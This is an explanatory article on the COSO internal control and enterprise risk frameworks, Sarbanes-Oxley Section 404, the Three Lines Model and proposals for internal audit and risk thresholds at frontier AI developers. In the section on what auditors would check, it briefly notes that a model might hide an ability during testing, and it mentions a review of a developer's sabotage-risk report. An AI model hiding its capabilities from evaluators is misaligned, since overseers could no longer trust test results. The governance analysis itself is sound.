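# The COSO internal control and risk management frameworks as templates for frontier AI governance

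## What the COSO frameworks require

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private American body that publishes guidance on how organizations should control their work and manage their risks. Five associations of accountants, financial executives and internal auditors sponsor it. Its best-known publication, *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, dates from 1992, and US public companies commonly use it for their legally required reports on their controls. In 2004 COSO added a companion framework on enterprise risk management (ERM), which means managing all of an organization's risks together and in line with its strategy, instead of department by department. Both frameworks grew out of corporate accounting. Writers on AI governance have since used them, and the corporate practices around them, as templates for the companies that build the most capable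 AI models.

### Origins in accounting fraud

Five sponsors formed COSO in the mid-1980s because they saw fraudulent financial reporting increasing, as COSO later told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Congress was considering legislation at the time, and the encyclopedia entry *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* describes the sponsors' initiative as the private sector's response. The sponsors paid for an independent inquiry, the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), known as the Treadway Commission after its chairman, former SEC commissioner James C. Treadway Jr.

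The six commissioners worked from October 1985 to September 1987. They tried to measure how common such fraud was but gave up because they could not estimate how many cases had gone undetected or had not been pursued by the authorities. They turned instead to its causes, arguing that the pressures and opportunities found in SEC enforcement cases existed to some extent in every company. They therefore placed responsibility first with top management, especially the chief executive, who "sets the tone". The remedies they favored included a vigilant audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) and an internal audit function. They gave outside accountants a "crucial, but secondary role".

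The commissioners defined the problem narrowly, as intentional or reckless conduct that makes financial statements materially misleading. They excluded violations of environmental and product safety rules because these don't necessarily make the accounts wrong. They saw the victims mainly as shareholders and creditors, but also listed employees, depositors and honest competitors.

COSO published its first internal control framework five years later. The accounting firm PwC wrote the current version, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), which keeps the original's core definition and five components. The revision turned concepts implicit in the 1992 text into 17 stated principles. It also extended the reporting objective beyond financial statements to non-financial and internal reports, which is one reason people outside accounting can use the framework.

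### Internal control and its five components

COSO defines internal control as a process that an organization's board, management and staff carry out "to provide reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" in three categories. Operations objectives concern effectiveness, efficiency and the safeguarding of assets. Reporting objectives concern the reliability and timeliness of internal and external reporting. Compliance objectives concern applicable laws and regulations. Reasonable assurance means a high but not absolute level of confidence, which COSO holds is the most any system can provide.

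An example shows how the components fit together. A manufacturer pays several hundred supplier invoices a month, and its managers worry that an employee could invent a supplier and collect the money.

COSO's "control environment" is the set of standards, structures and incentives within which people work, including the example set by the board and senior managers. It comes before any particular check on payments. Two of its principles are that the board should be independent of management and oversee internal control, and that the organization should hold individuals accountable for their control duties. At the manufacturer, the board has ruled that nobody, including the chief executive, may approve a purchase they requested. If a sales director once forced through an unapproved payment and was praised for speed, the staff will have learned that the rule is optional, and better paperwork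 at lower levels will not help much.

Risk assessment starts from objectives, which management must specify clearly enough for others to identify the risks to them. COSO also requires the organization to consider the potential for fraud and to watch for changes that could upset existing controls. For the manufacturer, the objective is to pay each genuine invoice once, in the right amount and on time. The risks include invented suppliers, duplicate invoices and a forged email asking the company to send a real supplier's money to a new bank account. When the company buys new payment software, its managers must reassess these risks.

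Control activities are actions that reduce those risks to an acceptable level. They can prevent an error or detect it afterwards, and people or software can perform them. COSO's principles here call for policies that state what the organization expects, procedures that put the policies into action, and general controls over technology. At the manufacturer, one employee registers new suppliers, a second matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note, and a third releases the payment. Accountants call this segregation of duties. The software enforces it by blocking any login from doing more than one of these jobs. A firm with a single bookkeeper cannot divide the work this way, so COSO allows it to use an alternative control, such as having the owner review the bank statement every month.

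Under information and communication, COSO asks the organization to obtain and use relevant, good-quality information, to tell staff what their control duties are, and to communicate with outsiders. For example, the employee who matches invoices needs to see the delivery notes and know whom to tell when one is missing. Suppliers need a number to call when their money does not arrive, since they are often the first to notice a diverted payment.

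Through monitoring, the organization evaluates whether the other components still work. It uses routines built into daily business, periodic separate reviews, or both, and promptly reports problems to the people who can fix them. The manufacturer's finance manager, for example, reads a weekly list of payments made without a matching order. Once a year the internal auditors, who are independent of management and report to the board, trace each payment in a sample back to a delivery. They find that two managers have been sharing a password, and they tell both the head of finance and the audit committee.

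### When COSO counts a system as effective

The shared password matters because COSO considers a system effective only if each of the five components and every relevant principle is present and functioning, and the components operate together. "Present" means that the organization has designed the component into the system and put it in place. "Functioning" means that the component continues to exist in daily practice. The manufacturer's separation of duties is present, since the manual and the software both provide for it, but it has stopped functioning between the two managers who share a login. "Operating together" means that the components jointly reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. They would fail this requirement if the auditors learned of a new kind of invoice fraud and nobody told the people who approve invoices.

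Management may not conclude that the system is effective if there is a major deficiency in any component or relevant principle, or in the way the components work together, even if the rest of the system is strong. But the organization largely determines what meeting this standard involves, because management and the board use their own judgment to decide how much control is enough and what level of risk is acceptable.

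A finding that control is effective also gives less assurance about some objectives than others. An organization with effective control can be reasonably confident that its reports follow the applicable standards and that it complies with the law. For operations, where outside events could have a significant effect that the organization cannot predict and mitigate, COSO says effective control means only that management understands how well it is running them. The manufacturer can expect its payment records to be right, but it has no such assurance that its main supplier will stay in business.

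### How the Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave the framework legal force

For its first decade, the 1992 framework was voluntary guidance for companies. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 to protect investors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the two main parts of Section 404 of the act in its *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Under 404(a), the management of every public company must assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. Under 404(b), the outside auditor of a larger company must test those controls and give an opinion on them, a step known as attestation. Management may not call its controls effective if it finds even one material weakness.

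The SEC's 2003 rules also require management to assess its controls against a recognized framework, issued by a body that followed due process and put its draft out for public comment, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The SEC identified COSO's framework as one that qualifies. A private committee's text thus became the usual basis for meeting a legal duty, though only for part of what the text covers. Section 404 concerns controls over financial reporting, and no auditor attests under it to a company's controls over product safety or anything else in the operations category.

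Congress and the SEC have since exempted many companies from attestation. As of June 2025, exempt companies included those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and those with less than $700 million in public hands and annual revenue under $100 million. Newly listed firms with revenue below $1.235 billion, called "emerging growth companies", were also exempt for up to five years. The main argument for these exemptions is cost. In a sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change.

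The exemptions let researchers estimate what outside checking is worth. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) compares the fees that small exempt firms saved with the harm from control problems they failed to disclose. According to the law blog freewritings.law (2018), the paper estimates the savings by comparing the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt firms from 2003 to 2014. Exempt firms saved a total of $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014. But firms that wrongly reported their controls as effective, and so did not fix them, lost $719 million in operating performance. Investors in these firms also learned of the problems late, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

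The two cost figures measure different things, so adding them would mislead. A delayed fall in share price mostly moves a loss from those who sold early to those who bought before the news came out. But the $719 million alone is nearly twice the savings. Shareholders of every exempt firm benefited from lower fees, while only those of the misreporting firms bore the costs. The result from Ge and colleagues bears on whether independent checking makes companies' statements about their own controls more truthful. Because they count gains and losses to shareholders, it cannot settle how such checking would affect people outside the company.

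Other evidence is more favorable to self-assessment. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examines companies with a market value below $150 million. After management assessment became compulsory for the smallest of them, material misstatements became less likely, and the improvement was larger than among slightly bigger companies that also needed an auditor's attestation. However, the bigger companies had been subject to attestation since 2004 and may have had less room to improve. SEC figures that GAO reproduces also show little difference between small companies exempt from attestation and mid-sized non-exempt ones. Excluding emerging growth companies, an average of 2.5 percent of the former and 2.7 percent of the latter issued material restatements each year from 2014 to 2016. The rate was 4 percent among emerging growth companies, which are also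 exempt. Restatement rates are an awkward measure because they count only the errors that somebody found, and exempt companies have fewer people looking for them.

Auditors also often miss weak controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. In 34 percent of cases, the auditor had issued an adverse opinion on internal control during the misstatement or in the year before it. In the rest, the auditor had approved the controls and revised that opinion only after the problem became public.

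The attestation rule may soon apply to far fewer companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to confine it to large companies, and to raise the threshold for "large" from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* adds that a company would have to be a reporting company for 60 months, up from 12, before it could count as large, so even a very large company would face no compulsory attestation in its first five years. In a letter opposing the proposal in its current form, the law professor Georgiev (2026) pointed out that about 81 percent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would be exempt by default. He argued that Congress had meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, and that the SEC would make it permanent for most of the market. More than $400 million in accounting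 fees also depends on the outcome, according to Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*.

### Enterprise risk management

Internal control is meant to help an organization meet objectives it has already chosen. In 2001, COSO began work on a framework that would also cover the choice of objectives. The resulting *Enterprise Risk Management — Integrated Framework* (2004) defines enterprise risk management (ERM) much as COSO defines internal control, as a process that the board, management and staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organization will meet its objectives. It adds that people apply the process when they set strategy, and that the process should keep risk within the organization's risk appetite, the broad types and amount of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of value.

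The 2004 framework has eight components. Five closely follow those of the internal control framework, and the other three are objective setting, event identification and risk response. Management must have a process for choosing objectives that fit the organization's mission and risk appetite. It must look for events that could help or hurt the organization, and return the helpful ones to planning as opportunities. It then chooses whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk. COSO also added strategic objectives to the three earlier categories and asked leaders to take a portfolio view by looking at the risks of all units together. The 2004 framework incorporates the whole internal control framework by reference.

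Suppose the manufacturer is thinking of replacing a dozen long-standing suppliers with several hundred cheaper ones abroad. Before deciding, it would use ERM to assess whether the savings justify the added exposure to fraud, delay and legal trouble, and whether another plan would suit it better. Once it has decided, it can use internal control to guard against improper payments.

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management—Integrating with Strategy and Performance* (2017), which replaced the 2004 version, observes that organizations often evaluate risk mainly for its effect on a strategy they have already chosen. COSO added two concerns that it considered more important to an organization's value: that the strategy might not fit the organization's mission and core values, and that each possible strategy brings its own risks. The revised text regroups the material into five components with 20 principles,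 as follows.

| Component (2017) | What it asks for | Examples among the 20 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Board oversight and a shared understanding of risk | The board oversees strategy; the organization defines the culture it wants |
| Strategy and objective-setting | Consideration of risk while choosing a direction | The organization defines its risk appetite; it evaluates alternative strategies |
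| Performance | Identifying, ranking and responding to risks | The organization assesses severity; it develops a portfolio view |
| Review and revision | Learning from results and from change | The organization assesses substantial change; it improves its risk management |
| Information, communication and reporting | A continual flow of information within the organization and from outside | The organization reports on risk, culture and performance |

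COSO also changed its definition of ERM, which it had described as a process in 2004. In 2017 it defined ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices with which an organization manages risk while "creating, preserving, and realizing value", and warned against treating it as a department, a list of risks or a checklist. *COSO From Cube to Helix*, from Financial Executives International, one of COSO's five sponsors, describes the change as a move from preserving value to helping create it. COSO says that integrating ERM throughout an organization helps to speed up growth and improve performance, and it presents risk as a source of opportunity as much as a constraint. Following the principles gives a board a reasonable expectation that the organization understands its risks and "strives to manage" them. This is a much weaker standard than the pass-or-fail test for internal control, and Section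 404 does not require an auditor to check it.

### Limits that COSO states itself

COSO acknowledges that its systems can fail. People make poor or biased judgments and simple mistakes. Two employees who are supposed to check each other can collude to steal. At the manufacturer, the person who registers suppliers and the person who matches invoices could split the proceeds of a false invoice, and every document would look right. Managers can override the controls, as when the head of finance orders a payment released and nobody dares refuse. External events can harm an organization even when all its controls work. In the 2004 ERM framework, COSO adds that those who decide on controls have to weigh their costs against their benefits, so they will choose to leave some risks in place.

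Override is the most awkward of these limits because the people who can override controls also design the system and report on it. It is also common. In a 2024 report cited by GAO, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners attributed 19 percent of fraud cases mainly to the override of existing controls and 32 percent mainly to a lack of controls. The usual remedy is an independent board and outside auditors, but the audit record above suggests that this works only part of the time.

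COSO also lists the suitability of the objectives themselves as a limit. It defines risk as the possibility that an event will occur and "adversely affect the achievement of objectives", and the objectives are the organization's own. The 2004 ERM framework likewise concerns objectives "established by a particular entity", and the 2017 version covers risks to strategy and business objectives. Harm to outsiders can still enter the assessment if a law forbids it, if it would damage the company's reputation or income, or if the board has made preventing it a goal. Both frameworks allow a board to adopt such a goal but don't require it. A false invoice at the manufacturer is a risk under any reading, because the company loses money. But a genuine invoice for a cheap, legal solvent that slowly poisons the neighbors' wells would pass every check on payments. Unless one of those conditions held,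 the company could leave the harm out of its risk assessment and still call its controls effective.

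## The Three Lines Model and internal audit at AI developers

*Leveraging COSO Across the Three Lines of Defense*, a 2015 paper by Anderson and Eubanks for COSO, describes COSO's internal control framework as "largely silent" on who in a company should carry out which of its requirements. The paper fills the gap with a division of labor now called the Three Lines Model, in which some people run the business, others support and challenge them, and independent internal auditors check both. The model belongs to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association and one of COSO's five sponsors. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has proposed that AI developers adopt it.

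### How the model divides the work

The model's origin is uncertain. Banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and it spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–08, which poor risk management had helped cause. The IIA issued its own version in 2013 and revised it in 2020, when it dropped "of defense" from the name.

The model, as described by the IIA (2023), has four actors: a governing body (usually the board of directors), management, internal audit, and outside providers of assurance such as external auditors. Management fills the first two lines. People in first-line roles deliver products and services and manage the risks of doing so. People in second-line roles, such as compliance, information security or ERM, give expert help with risk and monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether the arrangement works.

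Internal audit differs from the other two lines mainly in that it answers to the board. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets them without managers present. A chief risk officer may also report directly to the board, but the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. To protect their independence, internal auditors do not make management decisions or give assurance on work they recently ran. They therefore cannot block anything themselves and can only report to people who can.

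Anderson and Eubanks map COSO's 17 principles onto this structure. The board and senior managers have primary responsibility for the five principles of the control environment, and operating managers for the other twelve. Risk and compliance staff carry out ongoing monitoring, and internal audit gives assurance on all 17. COSO says an organization may view internal control through three lines. At the manufacturer described earlier, the employees who register suppliers and release payments work in the first line, the finance manager who reads the weekly list of unmatched payments has a second-line role, and the auditors who found the shared password are the third line.

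Anderson and Eubanks thought control was normally strongest with three separate and clearly defined lines. The IIA's 2020 revision loosened the model by treating the lines as roles instead of departments and letting one person hold both first- and second-line duties. Two companies can therefore both follow the model but differ greatly in how far they separate the people who take risks from the people who question them.

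The Three Lines Model also shares COSO's focus on the organization's own objectives. The IIA defines stakeholders broadly enough to include anyone the organization affects, but the board decides how much risk to accept, and internal auditors give assurance on matters related to the organization's objectives. If the manufacturer's directors had never made protecting the neighbors' wells an objective, an auditor could follow the model faithfully and have nothing to report about them.

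### Schuett's proposal

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022; journal version 2023), Schuett examines how AI companies could use the model to prevent harm to individuals, groups and society, and focuses less on risks to the companies themselves. He makes little use of COSO, naming its 2017 ERM framework as one of several that a developer could adapt and citing it on risk appetite, which directors can define only if they know the key risks. He draws mainly on the organizational practice that developed around such frameworks.

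He gives first-line responsibility to the senior researchers who lead each project at a research lab, or to the managers of each AI product at a large technology company. He has responsibility rise through middle management to one executive, such as the chief scientist or chief technology officer, and advises against splitting it at the top because that can dilute it. These people identify risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, and reduce them, for example by offering a model only through a controlled interface.

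Schuett proposes a second line made up of a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with legal and compliance staff. Large technology companies already have such teams, but they deal mostly with lawsuits, reputational damage and other business risks, so he would widen their duties. He would mostly avoid giving second-line duties to developers' safety, ethics and policy teams, since they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

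Large companies usually have internal auditors, but these auditors often neglect AI's risks to society. Schuett advises these companies to "bring AI to internal audit". Research labs usually have no internal auditors, so he advises them to "bring internal audit to AI" by setting up a new team or appointing at least one person. An ethics board could share the work if it is independent of management.

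Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The research lead reports that, according to the company's tests, the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the head of research wants to go ahead. The chief risk officer's team asks about the tests and learns that the researchers ran them without web search, which customers will have. The researchers repeat one test with search on. The result stays within the company's limit, and the chief risk officer tells the board's risk committee that the risk is acceptable.

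The internal auditors review how the company estimated the model's danger. They don't make their own estimate or vote on the release. They find that the researchers who built the model also chose and scored the tests, and that nobody appointed the second reviewer required by the company's safety policy. The chief audit executive tells the board's audit committee that the estimate may be right but that directors should not put much weight on it. The directors can order a delay, pay for an outside evaluation or release the model anyway. If they release it, the auditors have still done their job, and the public may never learn that the second review didn't happen.

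Schuett makes three arguments for the arrangement but says they all rest on plausibility because strong evidence is lacking. One is that it would expose gaps in responsibility, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. Schuett answers the possible objection that such gaps are rare or concern only minor risks by pointing to the many entries in the AI Incident Database, some classed as severe. He concedes that no public data show how many of those incidents came from gaps in responsibility.

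Schuett puts more weight on the argument that auditors would find practices that look good on paper but fail in use. Developers might answer that they already take special care when the stakes are high, but he would not rely on this. They might also answer that some of their staff do similar checks, but as far as he knows, these checks are not those employees' main job and the employees are not independent of management.

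Finally, he argues that outside directors need an ally inside the company because they work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. External auditors could also inform the board, but they may lack context or access to sensitive research, and they usually assess the company at only one point in time. He wants developers to have both internal and external auditors.

### What the auditors would check

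Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, looks at the third line more closely. He starts from five problems in governing frontier AI:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected.
- Developers struggle to stop a model from causing harm once people are using it.
- Models spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft.
- Risks are hard to assess, because many have no precedent and the methods are immature.
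- Developers mostly do not follow established practice in risk governance.

Internal audit is most directly relevant to the last two. An auditor can discover that the company's test for misuse is poor, but cannot make a model harder to misuse or steal.

Much of the work would therefore concern model evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. A developer may not have tested for a particular ability, so auditors would examine how it decides what to test and compare its choices with those of other companies. Test results may not carry over to real use, which auditors could gauge by trying to predict later results from earlier ones. The people who build a model often evaluate it too and have reasons to play down bad news, so auditors could sit in when they discuss the results. Finally, a model might hide an ability during testing. Auditors could look for such deception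 themselves, though few have the technical skill to do so.

Schuett would also have auditors commission mock attacks on the company's security and check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause would cost a great deal, so those who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the judgment was honest. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose boss threatens to fire them for warning about a model, though Schuett notes that this is not a typical task for internal audit.

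Schuett illustrates the value of an informed board with OpenAI, whose directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information. He admits that it is hard to say what internal auditors would have changed. The case is a weak example, because the directors did act on their distrust and most of them soon had to leave. Better information would not have given them more power to withstand the reaction to the dismissal.

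He concedes three limits. First, internal audit can slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company. Second, senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, so he wants outside auditors, independent testers and ethics boards as well. Third, the benefits depend on people who understand both auditing and AI, and there are few of them. Because developers should not "grade their own homework", he concludes that voluntary adoption is not enough and that regulators may eventually have to require internal audit.

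### Evidence and criticism

Companies use the model widely. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 percent of respondents said their organization followed it. That is not 75 percent of all 14,518, because the figure excludes people who did not know the model and, as the IIA's *A Global View of Financial Services Auditing* (2015) notes, response rates varied by question. In a 2021 survey of 415 audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent reported having adopted the model, as did 96 percent of those at financial institutions. The respondents in both surveys were auditors, who have a central place in the model, and neither survey measured whether it reduces harm.

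Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the Three Lines Model is effective. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited business units within the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The sample is small, and managers may perceive less risk after an audit even if the risk has not fallen. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, which are closer to COSO's original concerns than to the dangers of a new AI model. Schuett adds that researchers cannot easily run controlled trials on company structures, and that companies apply the Three Lines Model too differently to compare.

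Banks had adopted the model before some of their worst failures. A British parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2013 that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", in a passage that the consultancy page Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* reproduces. The most systematic critique comes from Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*. As Schuett summarizes it, they find four weaknesses:

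- First-line staff have incentives to put profit ahead of reducing risk.
- Second-line staff work too close to the profit-seekers and may absorb their attitudes.
- Second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line.
- Internal audit is only as good as the knowledge and experience of the individual auditors.

Their remedy is to count supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line that works closely with internal audit. The RENFORCE Blog (2016) makes the same case, arguing that banks need more cooperation between internal and external controllers.

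Schuett accepts that these shortcomings are real but replies that they do not discredit the model as a whole. He notes that practitioners have improved it over the years and now concentrate on making it more effective. He cites the view that a fourth line would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want structural changes. This reply addresses the proposal for a fourth line better than it addresses the weaknesses behind it. All four weaknesses could plausibly be worse at an AI developer, where researchers gain from fast releases and the few people able to challenge them tend to be colleagues from the same small field. Separate reporting lines do not change how researchers are paid or give auditors the training they lack.

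Experts on AI safety favor these structures, though less strongly than they favor testing. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 51 of 92 invited specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what leading developers should do. The average rating across all statements was 1.39 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

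| Practice | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 |
| Board risk committee | 1.4 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.0 |

ERM also drew the most "I don't know" answers (25.5 percent), and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know the term. They chose the sample partly from people they knew of, and they think the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. The scores show which practices this group favored in spring 2023, when few of them could have seen an internal audit team operating in an AI lab.

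### The European Union's Code of Practice

A version of this structure entered European AI regulation in July 2025 through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the drafting chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

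Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for "systemic risks" (the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models) into four duties that closely resemble the IIA's roles.

| Duty | Who holds it at a large developer | Lighter version for smaller companies | Nearest IIA role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | One board member may hold it | Governing body |
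| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them | None given | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive takes on the task | Second line |
| Assurance | For example, a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the process itself | Third line |

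The Code is stricter than the IIA on one point, since a large developer that follows this scheme must keep its chief risk officer out of research and product development. It also requires companies to give people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power. It lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as one sign of a healthy risk culture, which addresses Arndorfer and Minto's first complaint more directly than any reporting line could.

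But the table describes a safe harbor, a set of arrangements that counts as compliance. The underlying requirement is to allocate the four duties in a way that suits the company, and it mentions internal auditors only "if available". A signatory could therefore organize its assurance differently and defend the choice to the regulator.

The larger change from COSO is in the purpose of the checks. European law requires the company to manage systemic risk, so directors cannot leave it out of their objectives, although they still write the criteria for how much of it is acceptable.

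### Choices in setting up an audit team

The Code does not specify what internal auditors at an AI company would do day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) wrote *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* partly to guide companies on Commitment 8. The paper discusses four choices.

Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft), or the company's decision-making. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest, as users discover new ways around the safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay valid longer, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017 when attackers exploited known flaws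 it had not patched.

An outside firm can supply the whole audit team quickly and may look more independent, but the developer must then share its most sensitive information with the firm or limit what the auditors see. In-house staff know the company and keep its secrets internal, though outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent audit chief who brings in specialists as needed. They give the example of METR, an organization that tests AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the underlying evidence directly. This kind of review protects secrets, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the developer's answers.

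How often to audit is harder to settle, because most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. A yearly audit could miss three releases. They suggest annual reviews for governance and stable systems, more frequent reviews for the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after a surprise. Even a rapid review would last about half the time between two models, and it offers only limited assurance.

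The last choice is what auditors may see, which can range from organization charts and internal reports up to staff interviews, system logs and code. More technical access improves assurance but raises the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues propose tiered access, secure viewing rooms and time limits.

### What developers have disclosed

Alphabet and Microsoft had internal audit functions before Schuett wrote, as large listed companies usually do. In his later paper, Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function covering their AI risks, though he acknowledged that they might have such structures under other names. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence of anyone providing assurance on developers' overall governance or on compliance with their safety frameworks.

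OpenAI has since made the most publicly visible progress. In May 2024 it formed a safety committee to review its practices over 90 days and advise the board (Carrier Management, 2024). The original members included the chief scientist and the head of security, who are part of management in the IIA's terms and were partly reviewing their own work. By mid-2026 the company was also recruiting for an internal audit team it was building "from the ground up". Two of its job advertisements, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* and *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, place the team under Finance and list the risks it will assess as technology, cybersecurity, finance, compliance, operations and data. The list does not name model evaluations, though they could fit under several of these headings.

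According to the blogger Goryachev (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had second-line duties and assessed whether the company's models could aid biological or cyber attacks. Senior staff in separate teams now do that work. The IIA's model permits this because it allows companies to blend first- and second-line roles, but the arrangement makes it harder for a board to know whom to hold responsible. Goryachev observes that a company can abolish an oversight team with a single memo, though building one takes years.

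The Code may not make these arrangements much more visible to the public. Signatories must describe in their safety frameworks how they have divided responsibility, and must notify the EU's AI Office of those frameworks. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

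## Risk appetite and risk thresholds for frontier models

Under the European Code of Practice, a developer's own managers and directors still decide how much systemic risk to accept. COSO would treat this as a question of risk appetite, whereas safety engineers would ask how likely a given harm may be before the company must stop. These approaches lead to different limits, even though they use similar terms.

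### What COSO means by appetite and tolerance

COSO pairs risk appetite with risk tolerance, which applies the appetite to a specific objective. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a paper for COSO, describes a lender whose risk appetite is to keep loan losses at or below 0.25 percent of its portfolio. The lender has a low tolerance for exceeding that figure and expects managers to take significant corrective action if losses pass 0.28 percent.

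Tolerance in this sense is an acceptable range of performance and need not concern harm. In an example from COSO, a company aims to deliver 98 percent of orders on time and accepts anything from 97 to 100 percent. A company may also accept a wider range to save money. Rittenberg and Martens describe a maker of wood products that aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet but lets staff accept 1.5 if cheaper materials save at least 10 percent.

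Writers on AI usually use "tolerance" to mean the maximum acceptable level of risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends "risk tolerances" in its AI risk framework, and they treat the term as a synonym for limits on acceptable risk. Safety engineers use the term similarly and define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, whereas COSO's 2017 definition of risk also covers good outcomes.

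The two usages overlap in places. Rittenberg and Martens quote an organization that will not accept more than a 5 percent risk that a new line of business will cut its operating earnings by more than 5 percent over ten years. This limits both probability and severity, as a safety engineer's threshold would, but the loss is the organization's own.

According to COSO, managers set risk tolerance as part of enterprise risk management (ERM), and it must be set before internal control can begin. An auditor who finds that controls keep losses within tolerance has therefore not judged whether the tolerance was reasonable.

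### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of limit that companies or regulators can set in advance for an AI model.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training | The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | A first filter for models that need scrutiny |
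| Capability | What the model can do | The model can give working instructions for obtaining a biological weapon | The main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | The chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage may rise by only so many percentage points | The ideal basis for decisions, once estimates are reliable |

Training compute is easy to measure and to forecast before a model exists, but it is a poor predictor of the model's effects in the world. Capability is a better predictor, though harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. Only risk thresholds include all these factors, which is why they are so hard to apply.

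In most industries that use risk thresholds, a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with the limit before going ahead. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. Koessler and colleagues call this direct use. They cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. They also report that, for the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under a common British approach, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

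The figures use different units, so they need converting before comparison. An aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year at the aviation limit would have about a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year.

Indirect use means using the risk threshold to help set other rules. US nuclear regulators, for example, consult safety goals when deciding whether plants need new equipment or procedures. An AI developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It would use this map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and before each release the company only needs to test whether the model has reached it.

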